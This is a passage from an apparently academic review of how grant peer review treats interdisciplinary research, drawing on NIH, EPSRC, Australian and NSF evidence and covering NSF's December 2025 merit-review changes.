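$$E(Q\mid\text{what the reviewer knows})>U-B$$

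Suppose $U$ is 60 and $B$ is 5. The reviewer will then recommend related applications that seem to be worth between 55 and 60, although the money would do more good elsewhere. But the reviewer also estimates the quality of related work more precisely, so is less likely to mistake an application worth 40 for one worth 65. Researchers can separate the two effects in the data because bias helps related applications whether they are good or bad, while knowledge helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones.

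Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better researchers get cited more, so simply comparing related applicants with the rest would be misleading. Li therefore compared applicants related to permanent members of NIH committees with those related to temporary members, who have similar qualifications but different influence. If two applicants at the same meeting have each been cited by two reviewers, but one pair of reviewers is permanent and the other temporary, the first applicant is related to reviewers with more influence without necessarily being a better scientist.

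Li also needed a way to measure the quality of rejected applications. The NIH expects so much preliminary work for its large grants that applicants often publish the research even if they are turned down. Li matched the titles of nearly 100,000 applications to papers that the same people published soon afterwards, before any grant money could have affected the work much, and counted the citations to those papers.

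In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, for example from 20% to 20.6%. Committees with related members were also better at picking out applications whose papers were later cited. According to the American Economic Association's 2017 summary of the published study, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?*, excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. The benefit of expertise therefore slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Citations may exaggerate this difference, since a large, well-connected subfield produces both more citations and more related reviewers.

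### How both results can hold

Reviewers at the medical school were harsher on work near their own, while reviewers at the NIH favoured it. Boudreau and colleagues discuss an early version of Li's study and suggest several differences between the settings that might explain these opposite findings. The most obvious is that the NIH does not hide applicants' names.

The two studies also measure closeness differently. A reviewer who has cited an applicant has usually found that applicant's work useful, whereas keyword overlap also includes rivals and people whose work the reviewer thinks is poor. Suppose detailed knowledge of a topic lowers a reviewer's score by 0.9 points, and recognising the name of a respected colleague raises it by 1.2. Proposals close to the reviewer would then lose 0.9 points in a blind competition, but those from respected colleagues would gain a net 0.3 in an open one,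 even though the reviewer notices the same faults.

Boudreau and colleagues measured reviewers' individual scores, while Li measured committees' decisions. An NIH reviewer might find more faults in a proposal than the other committee members do and still persuade them that the topic deserves funding. Li could not check this because the NIH destroys reviewers' individual scores after each meeting.

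Both studies suggest that disciplinary panels may disadvantage interdisciplinary teams. Such a team probably has fewer admirers on any one panel than a specialist does, so it gets less of the favour that Li found. The panel is also less able to judge the quality of the team's proposal. Li's model implies that poor information harms the strongest proposals most, because they would gain most from an accurate assessment, and that it may even help weak ones. The gap in success rates could therefore understate the loss of good research. Li didn't measure interdisciplinarity, so nobody has tested this in the NIH data.

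### How a small penalty becomes a funding gap

A funding threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in awards. Suppose that final scores follow a bell curve, that interdisciplinary and disciplinary scores have the same spread, and that both kinds of proposal face the same threshold. The only difference is that interdisciplinary proposals score lower on average by $\delta$ standard deviations. If disciplinary proposals have a success rate of $s$, the threshold is $t=\Phi^{-1}(1-s)$ standard deviations above their average, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The success rate of interdisciplinary proposals is then

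$$1-\Phi(t+\delta)$$

In the fitted line that Bromham and colleagues published for Australia, the success rate falls from 20.5% for single-code proposals to 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary. A rate of 20.5% puts the threshold 0.824 standard deviations above the average, and a rate of 14.7% puts it 1.049 above. The difference, about 0.23 standard deviations, is the penalty that would produce the whole gap. The same penalty has different effects at other success rates:

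| Success rate without penalty | With penalty | Percentage points lost | Share of awards lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.1% | 8.9 | 18% |
| 25% | 18.4% | 6.6 | 26% |
| 20.5% | 14.7% | 5.8 | 28% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 3.4 | 34% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.9 | 39% |

As funding gets tighter, the gap in percentage points shrinks, but interdisciplinary applicants lose a larger share of their awards. An agency that tracks only the gap in points could think its reviewers were becoming fairer when they had not changed.

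The exact figures depend on the assumed bell curve. If the penalty instead multiplied the odds of success by 0.67 at every success rate, as in the Australian regression, the 10% rate would fall to 6.9% and the 5% rate to 3.4%. The share of awards lost would still grow as success rates fell, but only to about a third.

One mildly hostile reviewer could produce a penalty of 0.23 standard deviations. If the final score is the average of three reviews, that reviewer would only have to mark every interdisciplinary proposal down by about 0.68 standard deviations of the final scores. *Research Funding*, an article in favor of awarding some grants by lottery, cites a computer simulation by Day that also found that very small biases can skew funding rates.

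The gap could arise even without a penalty, as in the earlier example of two bell curves with the same average but different spreads. A spread about a fifth smaller for interdisciplinary scores would alone produce the whole Australian gap.

Disagreement between reviewers could reduce the spread of average scores, because high and low scores cancel out. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) cites evidence that experts from different disciplines agree considerably less than experts from the same one. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early study of NSF reviews found agreement between individual reviewers of 0.17 to 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

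Suppose the correlation between any two reviewers' scores is 0.30 for disciplinary proposals and 0.15 for interdisciplinary ones, and individual scores are equally spread for both. By the formula given earlier for the average of three reviews, the spread of average scores would be about 10% smaller for interdisciplinary proposals. If 20.5% of disciplinary proposals won funding, only 18.0% of interdisciplinary ones would. Those correlations are invented, but they would account for more than two fifths of the Australian gap even if no reviewer were biased and the interdisciplinary proposals were no worse. Recruiting fairer reviewers would not remove this part of the gap, and getting more reviews for interdisciplinary proposals alone would widen it. Averages of six reviews lie closer together than averages of three, so fewer of them reach a threshold well above the average score. With six reviews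 each and the same threshold, only about 13% of interdisciplinary proposals would win funding.

### Three reviewers who disagree

Choosing reviewers who know the subject may not make them agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders from 2013 to 2024. Outside experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, so removing the most eccentric reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. The study was observational, since the funders matched reviewers to applications, and they may have sent the hardest cases to outside experts.

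What happens to a proposal with scattered scores depends on how the funder combines them. Take three proposals, each with three scores on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing quotas (ecology and economics) | 7, 5, 3 | 5.00 | 3 | 7 |
| Fish migration (ecology) | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 | 5 | 5 |
| Seagrass loss (ecology) | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 5 | 6 |

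A funder that has money for one project and ranks by average score picks the seagrass study and ranks the other two equally. If the funder ranks by the lowest score, which gives every reviewer something like a veto, the quota study comes last. If the funder favors proposals with one strong supporter, the quota study comes first. The Finnish rule described earlier, which sends a proposal to the panel if one reviewer rates it highly, is a mild version of this last approach.

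If three reviewers' scores vary independently around a proposal's true merit in a bell curve, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below that merit and the highest is 0.85 above. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 point for disciplinary proposals and 1.5 for interdisciplinary ones. Ranking by the lowest score then puts interdisciplinary proposals an average of 0.42 points behind disciplinary ones of equal merit, and ranking by the highest puts them ahead by the same amount.

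When reviewers' scores are averaged, one reviewer can effectively veto a proposal if money is tight. If the funding threshold is an average of 5, a proposal with one score of 3 can still win if the other two are 6s. If the threshold rises to 6, it can't win even with two perfect scores of 7, because the average is only 5.67. *Research Funding* makes the same complaint about American medical grants, where one negative assessment is often enough to get a proposal rejected when little money is available.

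Letting reviewers see each other's scores can hurt a proposal they disagree about. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes field experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 projects. The experimenters varied whether the scores they showed evaluators were better or worse than the evaluators' own, and how close the other evaluators' expertise was to theirs. Evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing worse ones than to raise them after seeing better ones. The closeness of the other evaluators' expertise had no measurable effect.

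In the quota study, the enthusiast might therefore come down from 7 to 6 while the critic stays at 3. The average would fall from 5.00 to 4.67, below that of the migration study, whose reviewers agreed. If interdisciplinary proposals divide reviewers more often, they would also lose marks this way more often, even if no reviewer objected to their being interdisciplinary. This also gives funders a reason to record scores before reviewers see each other's.

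A funder could protect divisive proposals by reserving some awards for those with one strong supporter. Guthrie and colleagues discuss the related idea of treating disagreement between reviewers as a sign of innovative research with high potential and high risk. But reviewers also disagree when one has misread the proposal or likes it for a bad reason. Li's results suggest that the strongest supporter will often work in the applicant's own area and be both the best informed judge and the most biased. A funder that ignored such supporters would avoid some favouritism but lose the opinions of those most likely to recognise a good project.

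## Whether interdisciplinary work is weaker: evidence from publications and careers

Panels may fund interdisciplinary proposals less often because the proposals are weaker. Researchers have tested this by looking at the publications and careers that interdisciplinary work produces, and their findings conflict. In British engineering, teams that covered more fields won fewer grants but did better with the ones they won. Across 26 countries, interdisciplinary grants led to fewer papers than disciplinary grants did.

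### What results can reveal about proposals

Funders rarely learn what a rejected project would have achieved. Li's study of the National Institutes of Health is an exception, but it did not measure interdisciplinarity. Most other studies cover only funded projects, which have already passed the review whose fairness is in question.

The following estimates use the Australian success rates of 20.5% for single-code proposals and 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary ones, and assume that quality follows a bell curve and reviewers judge it perfectly. If both kinds of proposal are equally good but reviewers hold interdisciplinary ones to a higher standard, the funded interdisciplinary proposals will be better than the other funded ones by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. If interdisciplinary proposals are weaker and face the same standard, the funded ones will be worse by only 0.05, because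 the panel has already removed most of the weak proposals. With less accurate reviewers, the first difference would be smaller and the second larger. A study therefore needs many grants and a good measure of quality to tell whether reviewers are biased or interdisciplinary proposals are weaker.

Citations are the usual measure of a paper's success, but they depend heavily on how often papers in each field cite others. *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and scientific impact* (Larivière and Gingras, 2009) found that papers drawing on disciplines that cite heavily tend to receive more citations. Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field helps, but an interdisciplinary paper has more than one field. If biology papers average 30 citations and mathematics papers average 6, a paper that combines the two and receives 15 has half the average for biology but two and a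 half times the average for mathematics.

*Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (2022) reports that highly interdisciplinary papers take longer to reach their citation peak, so citation counts after only a few years will undervalue them. Judging papers by journal prestige instead would bring back the disciplinary standards that the comparison is meant to avoid. *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015) describes a British study in which the top journals in a business school journal ranking covered a narrower range of subjects than the lower-ranked ones.

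### Citations to interdisciplinary papers

Larivière and Gingras examined all the papers from 2000 in a large citation database. They measured a paper's interdisciplinarity by the share of its references to other disciplines, and found no clear overall relationship between that share and citations. In every discipline, however, papers with very low or very high shares were poorly cited. *Role of Interdisciplinarity in Computer Sciences* (2017) reports the same pattern within computing.

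Combining distant fields looks more promising in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (Larivière, Haustein and Börner, 2015), which examines pairs of subdisciplines cited together in 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers. For 69.9% of the pairs, labelled "win-win", papers citing both subdisciplines had higher impact, and only 3.3% were "lose-lose". But researchers who manage to publish papers combining distant fields may be unusually able, in which case the citations reflect their ability more than the combination of fields.

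In *The interdisciplinarity dilemma*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2022) compared papers by the same researcher, using 23,926 articles by 6,105 researchers at the University of Florida. A researcher's papers received more citations when they drew on more disciplines, but fewer when they drew on those disciplines more evenly or when the disciplines were further apart.

This is some of the better evidence that the Australian panels had a point. The Australian distance score mainly reflects balance and disparity, so it is highest for the kind of work that attracted fewer citations in Florida. But work with fewer citations is not necessarily less valuable. Fontana and colleagues found that the more balanced papers were also cited across a wider range of fields, which is arguably what a funder of interdisciplinary research is paying for.

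Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, found that interdisciplinary researchers published fewer papers but received more citations. The study compared published papers with unpublished working papers and traced the lower output mainly to the difficulty of doing the work, not to journal reviewers. A panel that expects fewer papers from an interdisciplinary team may therefore be correct, but it would be wrong to judge the project's value by the number of papers.

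### British engineering grants

None of those studies connects a project's results to the decision to fund it. *Evaluation in Research Funding Agencies* (Banal-Estañol, Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, 2019) connects the two for EPSRC, Britain's research council for engineering and the physical sciences. It covers 17,835 applications from 1996 to 2007 that involved engineers at 40 universities. EPSRC funded 34% of them.

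Their test compares two effects of the same characteristic. Let $f$ be the value that the agency places on an application, $g$ the quality of the eventual research and $D$ the diversity of the team. The agency is biased against diversity if

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial D}>0\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\partial f}{\partial D}<0$$

Under this definition, diversity must improve the research but reduce the chance of funding. If diversity made the research worse, the agency would have a good reason to penalise it. The definition is demanding, because it excludes an agency that rewards diversity far less than it deserves.

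To measure results, Banal-Estañol and colleagues searched for papers that acknowledged one of 1,493 EPSRC grants from 2005 to 2007. They found 963 papers, published from 2008 to 2010, and counted their citations up to April 2016, adjusting for field and year. They classed a project as successful if its citation total put it in the top quarter of funded projects.

The researchers had no results for rejected applications, so they used a statistical correction that estimates funding and later success together. This method needs a variable that affects the chance of funding but not the quality of the research. They chose the share of requested money that EPSRC awarded in each quarter, since a team that applies in a quarter when that share is high is more likely to win without being any better. The correction works only if teams don't time their applications to suit the budget. That assumption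 is reasonable because applicants could not see the budget or the number of competitors in advance.

The researchers' earlier publications and their PhDs supplied the measures of diversity:

| Characteristic of the team | Chance of funding | Chance of later success |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that other members add to the leader's | Lower | Higher |
| Simpson diversity of the team's fields | Lower | No clear effect |
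| Number of fields in the team | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Differences in how applied the members' work is | Lower | No clear effect |
| Number of outside universities where members took their PhDs | Lower | Higher |
| Differences in members' past citations | Lower | No clear effect |

Banal-Estañol and colleagues conclude that EPSRC was biased against diverse teams, but their evidence is weaker for interdisciplinarity in particular. Only one measure of a team's fields, the number that members add to the leader's, meets their full definition of bias. The other measure that clearly meets it is based on where team members studied, which has little to do with disciplines. Still, no measure in the table made teams significantly less likely to succeed in their research. One would expect some to do so if EPSRC had marked diverse teams down for being weaker.

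Reviewers disliked an even split between fields in the team leader's own publications. Leaders with such a record won less often, while the number of fields alone made no clear difference. For example, an engineer who had published equally in engineering and biology was at a disadvantage, while one with only a few biology papers was not.

The penalty also largely disappeared when the leader was a full professor, although diverse teams led by professors did no better or worse afterwards than other diverse teams. Reviewers apparently trusted an eminent leader to hold a diverse team together. If the penalty had reflected a real weakness of diverse teams, those led by professors should have had better results than the others.

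One reason for caution is that Banal-Estañol and colleagues measured the diversity of the people, not of the project, and a mixed team can propose conventional research. Another is that the 963 papers amount to fewer than one per grant, so "success" partly means having published anything by 2010. Counting only the top quarter as successes also favours teams with erratic results. If two kinds of team have the same average but one has a 20% wider spread, about 29% of its projects will reach a threshold that 25% of the others reach. Banal-Estañol and colleagues got similar results with other definitions of success, but could not estimate the spread. A council might reasonably prefer the erratic teams if it wants breakthroughs more than reliable returns.

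### Manuscripts that journals accepted and rejected

Journals keep records of the manuscripts they reject, and these describe finished work, unlike rejected grant proposals. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) analysed 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 Institute of Physics journals from 2018 to 2022. It used a version of the Stirling index to score each manuscript's topic interdisciplinarity, based on the title and abstract, and its knowledge-base interdisciplinarity, based on the references. An ecology paper that uses economists' methods, for example, might have a narrow topic and a broad knowledge base.

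The two scores had opposite associations with the outcome:

| One standard deviation more | Chance of acceptance | Chance that a review is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Topic interdisciplinarity | −1.2 points | −0.4 points |
| Knowledge-base interdisciplinarity | +0.9 points | +0.7 points |

These figures come from models that include only one score at a time. The scores have a correlation of 0.56, so each partly hides the other's effect. When Xiang and colleagues put both scores in one model, the two coefficients for acceptance roughly doubled, which corresponds to about 2 percentage points in each direction.

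Xiang and colleagues call the effects surprisingly small, but they report them per standard deviation, which is a small change in interdisciplinarity. A project split evenly between two unrelated fields scores 0.5 on their measure and 1 on the Australian one. Moving from 0 to 0.5 on their topic measure lowers the log odds of acceptance by 0.13, or by 0.22 among manuscripts with equally broad references. These drops are about a third to a half of the Australian penalty of 0.40.

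Broad references reduce the penalty for a broad topic. Xiang and colleagues say the penalty disappears when the references are broad enough, but by their coefficients this happens only when references are about 2.3 standard deviations broader than average. At one standard deviation above average, more than half of the penalty remains.

Outcomes also varied by type of journal. At journals that the publisher lists as interdisciplinary or under several subjects, both kinds of interdisciplinarity were associated with better outcomes. At single-discipline journals, both were associated with lower acceptance, although reviewers there still favoured broad references. If interdisciplinary manuscripts were simply worse, they should have done badly at both types of journal. But authors choose where to submit, so the interdisciplinary journals may have received better interdisciplinary manuscripts.

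Xiang and colleagues could account for a manuscript's quality only through its authors' earlier publications and citations. They also had to leave out more than two fifths of the 224,259 submissions, because they could find a manuscript's references only if it had a record in a public database. Manuscripts that no journal published are the least likely to have such a record. If many of these unpublished manuscripts had broad topics, the true penalty is larger than the estimate.

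In journal review, as in grant review, specialists decide whether work partly outside their field deserves a scarce place. The field codes on a grant application describe its topic more than its sources, so the topic penalty is the more relevant of the two results. But journal reviewers can examine the findings, while grant reviewers must guess whether the fields can be combined at all, which leaves more room for doubt about an unfamiliar combination. The journals accepted just over half of the manuscripts in the sample, and rejected manuscripts could be submitted elsewhere. A grant applicant is much less likely to succeed and may have only one suitable funder. The physics journals also received few papers that joined the natural and social sciences, so the results are weak evidence about teams of, say, computer scientists and philosophers.

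### Careers of interdisciplinary researchers

Sun, Livan and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding*, found that interdisciplinary researchers in Britain won more grants than others, whereas one would expect them to win fewer if interdisciplinary proposals failed more often. They used 44,419 grants that the seven research councils awarded from 2006 to 2018, and treated researchers as interdisciplinary if they had won money from at least two councils.

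Sun and colleagues paired each of these researchers with a similar one funded by a single council. They matched 958 pairs on their universities' total funding, their number of grants, and the size, length and team size of those grants. The interdisciplinary researchers' papers received fewer citations within five years. When Sun and colleagues ranked each grant's total citations against those of other grants from the same council and year, the interdisciplinary researchers' grants were about 3.4 percentile points below their partners' grants.

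They then matched 709 pairs on their records from 2006 to 2010, including citations, and followed them until 2018. The interdisciplinary researchers led an average of 0.23 more grants (95% interval about 0.03 to 0.43), and their grants ranked 3.4 percentile points higher in value. Fontana and colleagues found that more interdisciplinary researchers in Florida also won more grants but earned lower wages.

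Sun and colleagues had no data on rejections, so interdisciplinary researchers could have won more grants per person even if each of their proposals was less likely to succeed. At a success rate of 20.5%, ten proposals yield about two grants. At 14.7%, it takes 14 proposals to win as many, and 15 or 16 to win 0.23 more. Someone whose work interests several councils has more places to apply, so they could plausibly submit more proposals.

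The definition may also help reconcile the results. A chemist who wins one grant for pure chemistry and another for pure biology counts as interdisciplinary, even though neither proposal combined the two fields. Sun and colleagues may have partly measured the advantage of being able to write good disciplinary proposals in two fields.

The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed early. To count as interdisciplinary, a researcher had to win at least two grants, and most British research council grants go only to people with permanent posts. Suppose 100 researchers of each kind start out, and 60 of the disciplinary researchers survive and win an average of 3 grants each, while 40 of the interdisciplinary researchers survive and win an average of 3.23. The interdisciplinary survivors look more successful, but the disciplinary group won 1.8 grants per person who started and the interdisciplinary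 group won 1.3.

In American biomedicine, the most interdisciplinary researchers tend to stop publishing earlier than their peers. Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, followed 154,021 people who received biomedical PhDs between 1970 and 2013. They measured how much of each person's early work cited other disciplines, and counted a publishing career as ended after five years without a paper. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing within about eight years. Among people between the 10th and 75th percentiles, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. Those who kept publishing tended to become less interdisciplinary, perhaps because they had learned what their departments rewarded.

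Some of those who stopped may have left for good jobs in industry, but Berkes and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who crossed boundaries had, if anything, worse placements and earnings. The top 1% is also an extreme group of roughly 1,500 people, so their outcomes are weak evidence about researchers who combine two fields in moderation.

In the same data, a paper one standard deviation more interdisciplinary than another by the same author was 2.4 percentage points less likely to flop, meaning to receive 11 citations or fewer. About two thirds of this effect came from the poor record of papers that cited no other discipline. Because Berkes and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the result doesn't show whether the people who left were better or worse researchers than those who stayed. It does suggest that if their papers were weak, crossing disciplines was not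 the reason.

### Interdisciplinary papers from disciplinary grants

The most direct evidence that interdisciplinary grants achieve less comes from Park, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Interdisciplinary Papers Supported by Disciplinary Grants Garner Deep and Broad Scientific Impact*. They linked 350,000 grants from 164 agencies in 26 countries to 1.3 million papers published from 1985 to 2009. Interdisciplinary papers generally had high impact, and interdisciplinary grants tended to produce interdisciplinary papers. But these grants produced fewer papers than disciplinary grants, and their interdisciplinary papers had substantially less impact than those supported by disciplinary grants. Highly interdisciplinary papers supported by deeply disciplinary grants were the most successful, receiving more citations both inside and outside their core discipline.

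Park and colleagues conclude that interdisciplinary research needs deep disciplinary expertise and investment. A sceptical funder could go further and argue that disciplinary panels already fund the best interdisciplinary work, so the gap in success rates does little harm.

Their data support part of this. Disciplinary grants clearly lead to some excellent interdisciplinary papers, which a success rate based on proposals misses. An ecologist with a grant to study fish stocks may notice that fuel prices explain where boats go, and bring in an economist. But the ecologist can drop the idea if it looks unpromising, whereas a team with an interdisciplinary grant has to carry out the combination it promised. Because of this freedom, disciplinary grants would produce better interdisciplinary papers even if both teams were equally capable. Well-established researchers are also more likely to hold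 several disciplinary grants at once, and Park and colleagues found that such grants did particularly well in combination.

The weak results of interdisciplinary grants are harder to dismiss. If panels everywhere held interdisciplinary proposals to a higher standard, the funded projects should have done better than others, as the most mixed teams at EPSRC did. The results may differ because many interdisciplinary grants come from special programmes with their own budgets, which may fund proposals that would have lost in open competition. EPSRC's ordinary grants did not have this protection. Comparing interdisciplinary and disciplinary grants from the same competition would remove this difference in funding, and following their results for ten years or more would allow for citations that accumulate slowly.

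Even if disciplinary grants produce the best papers on average, they cannot replace every interdisciplinary grant. An ecologist can add an economist to a project that already works as ecology, but a study that needs models of both the fishing fleet and the fish stock from the start would have to win its own grant. Park and colleagues have no record of the proposals for such studies that were rejected.

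## How the National Science Foundation assigns and reviews proposals

At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), review panels only advise. A program officer, who works for the agency, chooses the reviewers and recommends an award or a rejection. The officer can therefore recommend funding an interdisciplinary proposal that a disciplinary panel marked down, or rejecting one that the panel liked. Since December 2025 NSF has given its officers more freedom, but it has also lost a third of its staff and plans to close the directorate that funds the social sciences.

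### From funding call to recommendation

NSF evaluated about 40,000 proposals in fiscal 2024 and made 11,000 awards, a success rate of about 27.5%. Applicants respond to a funding call, which usually belongs to a program within one of NSF's directorates. These are its main divisions by subject, such as Biological Sciences, computing (CISE) and the social, behavioral and economic sciences (SBE). Until recently, the team behind the study of fishing quotas could have chosen between an ecology program and an economics program. Their choice would have determined which program officer handled the proposal first, though that officer could have transferred it or shared it with another program.

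The officer then chooses between ad hoc review, in which experts write separate assessments, and a panel, whose members also meet. In slides on the process, NSF (2019) describes ad hoc reviewers as specialists and panellists as having broader scientific knowledge. The officer can also use both methods or send a proposal with crosscutting themes to several panels. The quota study, for example, might go to an ecology panel and also get an ad hoc review from a fisheries economist.

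Most proposals go to a panel. The figures below come from NSF (2016) and NSF's *FY 2021 Merit Review Digest* (2023):

| Method of review | Share of proposals, fiscal 2015 | Share of proposals, fiscal 2021 | Average reviewers per proposal, fiscal 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel only | 65% | 69% | 3.8 |
| Panel and ad hoc | 25% | 23% | 4.8 |
| Ad hoc only | 5% | 6% | 3.8 |

Panels considered 92% of proposals in 2021, continuing a shift towards panels that had begun by 2000. Combining a panel with outside reviews is probably the most useful method for an interdisciplinary proposal, because it adds a specialist the panel lacks, but the share of proposals reviewed this way fell slightly. These figures predate the changes of December 2025.

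NSF program officers review a few proposals themselves, without sending them to outside experts. These include EAGER proposals, for early exploratory work, and RAISE proposals, which are specifically for interdisciplinary research. These routes avoid disciplinary panels, but the applicant has to interest the program officers first.

After the review, the officer weighs the panel's advice against the program's budget and its other projects. Suppose a program can fund 10 of 40 proposals, and the panel puts 6 in its top group and 12 in the next. The officer would probably fund the 6 and then choose 4 of the 12. The officer might choose the quota study because the program has nothing else on fisheries, even if several of the 12 had slightly better reviews. Officers can do much less for a proposal that the panel put at the bottom, since they must justify their recommendations to their superiors.

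Senior NSF staff review award recommendations, according to *Chapter III* of the agency's guide to proposal procedures. Even a small conference grant that needs no outside review requires the division director's agreement and final sign-off from the Chief Science Officer. In November 2026, NSF dropped, at least for now, a plan to align its grantmaking with a White House proposal that would give political appointees power to approve grants (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*).

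Reviewers apply two criteria: intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (the potential to benefit society). NSF has no separate criterion for how well a project integrates its fields, although Oxley recommends one. The lack of one could hurt a study like Bammer's heroin project, which was useful as a whole but pedestrian by the standards of some of the disciplines involved. Its broader impacts might be excellent, but each reviewer could find its intellectual merit ordinary. In a survey for the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), 61% of NSF staff said they gave more weight to intellectual merit, and about a third said they weighted the two equally.

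### Co-review and shared costs

When a proposal overlaps another program, the officer who receives it can ask that program to consider it jointly. In this arrangement, called co-review, the other program's officer can suggest reviewers, put the proposal before a second panel and pay part of the cost.

Sharing the cost helps because a panel has little reason to spend its money on another field's research. If the quota study costs $600,000 and the ecology program has $6 million, paying for the whole study would take 10% of the program's budget, and about half of that money would go to economics. If the economics program pays half, the ecology program spends 5% of its budget and still gets all the ecology research.

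But a second program can also turn the proposal down, so whether co-review helps depends on what happens when the programs disagree. Suppose each program would independently support 25% of the proposals it sees. If a co-reviewed proposal needs both programs to agree, about 6% succeed. If either program can pay for the whole project, about 44% do. The programs' decisions would normally be correlated, which brings both figures closer to 25%. Officers can also negotiate. For instance, an ecology officer might offer to pay two thirds of the cost when the economists are only mildly interested.

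Co-review works best when both program officers have time and money to spare, and NSF's officers now have less time. It also requires a second program, and there may soon be no second program in the social sciences.

### The changes of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 NSF's leadership sent staff a memorandum, OD 26-02, titled *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025). A 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog of proposals and cancelled panels, the workforce had shrunk, and NSF had to commit as much of its 2026 budget as possible by the end of September. The memo made these changes:

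- **Number of reviews:** A full proposal that requires external review now needs at least two reviews instead of three. The panel's summary of its discussion does not count as one of them.
- **Internal review:** An NSF employee with the right expertise and no conflict of interest may supply one of the two, but only in rare cases where the officer has failed to get two external reviews.
- **Panel discussion:** Officers may recommend an award without panel discussion if the individual reviews support it. They could already reject low-scoring proposals this way, and the memo strongly encourages it. Panellists can no longer insist on discussing a proposal that an officer has set aside.
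- **Feedback:** Most panel summaries should be three to five sentences long.
- **Exceptions:** NSF will consider exceptions case by case, according to the scale and scope of the investment. Interdisciplinary competitions are one of the examples.

The new rules took effect on 15 December, according to *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* by the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), which lobbies for the social sciences in Washington.

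The exception could cover a competition that NSF sets up for interdisciplinary research, but it would not cover the quota study merely because the study is interdisciplinary if it went to an ordinary ecology program. The officer could still ask for a third or fourth review, since two is only the minimum, but the memo encourages officers to schedule no more reviewing than they need to reach that minimum.

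Reviews per proposal could therefore fall by more than the minimum, which dropped from three to two. NSF conducted 187,829 reviews in fiscal 2024, or about 4.7 per proposal. With two reviews each, 40,000 proposals would get 80,000 reviews, a cut of more than half. Few officers are likely to use only two reviews for every proposal.

#### More room for a sympathetic officer

The new freedom could help an interdisciplinary proposal with well-matched reviewers. If a fisheries economist and a marine ecologist both rate the quota study as excellent, the officer can now recommend an award without sending it to an ecology panel, where it would be the only proposal with any economics. This is a little like the system at COST, where matched experts worked separately at first and interdisciplinary proposals got similar scores to the rest.

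Skipping the discussion also removes some of the risks Oxley observed. For example, an officer who acted on the individual reviews of the COVID project would have avoided the discussion that turned one of its supporters against it.

Internal review may help too. If the officer does not know the subject, any other officer who does and has no conflict of interest can write the review. For example, an ecology officer who cannot find an economist could ask a colleague who knows economics, and that colleague may also have money for co-review.

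The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, supports part of this approach. Its February 2026 findings described program directors as essential and said they should be empowered to make decisions and build a portfolio. But the Board also recommended inviting reviews from a wider range of disciplines, which will be difficult if program directors seek fewer reviews.

#### Fewer kinds of expertise

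Two reviewers can cover two fields, but perhaps neither can judge how the fields fit together. If the quota study also involved fisheries law, two reviewers would probably leave at least one of its three fields without an expert. Suppose each reviewer an officer recruits has a 30% chance of understanding both ecology and economics. The chance of getting at least one such reviewer is then 66% with three reviewers and 51% with two.

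The memo assumes that officers generally know enough to make recommendations without the usual three or more reviews. That is reasonable when an ecologist handles an ecology proposal, but much less so when half of the project is economics. That is when the officer most needs outside opinions, and finding suitable reviewers for an unusual combination of fields takes longer than finding two more ecologists.

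The rules on panel discussion could also hurt interdisciplinary proposals. In one of Oxley's NordForsk cases, a panellist persuaded the rest of the panel that a proposal was excellent after external reviewers had severely criticised it. At NSF, an officer may now reject a proposal with low individual scores before the panel discusses it, and a panellist who disagrees cannot demand a discussion. The officer can still choose to hold one, but has to notice that the scores might be low because the reviewers were a poor match for the proposal.

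Fewer reviews also make the result depend more on luck. The table below uses the invented correlations from earlier, 0.30 between any two reviewers of a disciplinary proposal and 0.15 for an interdisciplinary one. It assumes that both kinds of proposal have the same average score, that scores follow a bell curve and that 20.5% of disciplinary proposals win. If $r$ is the correlation and $n$ the number of reviews, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects something reviewers agree on is

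$$\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Reviews per proposal | Agreed share, disciplinary | Agreed share, interdisciplinary | Interdisciplinary success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63% | 41% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 56% | 35% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 46% | 26% | 19.1% |

With fewer reviews, interdisciplinary proposals win slightly more often because their average scores are more spread out, but the winners are less likely to be the best proposals. With two reviews, about three quarters of the variation in interdisciplinary scores comes from disagreement between reviewers. A smaller gap in success rates after 2025 would therefore not show that NSF had become better at judging interdisciplinary work.

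*Chance and consensus in peer review*, cited by Porter and Rossini (1985) in *Peer Review of Interdisciplinary Research Proposals*, reports an experiment in which a new set of reviewers independently evaluated 150 NSF proposals. The results indicated that winning a grant depends to a significant extent on chance.

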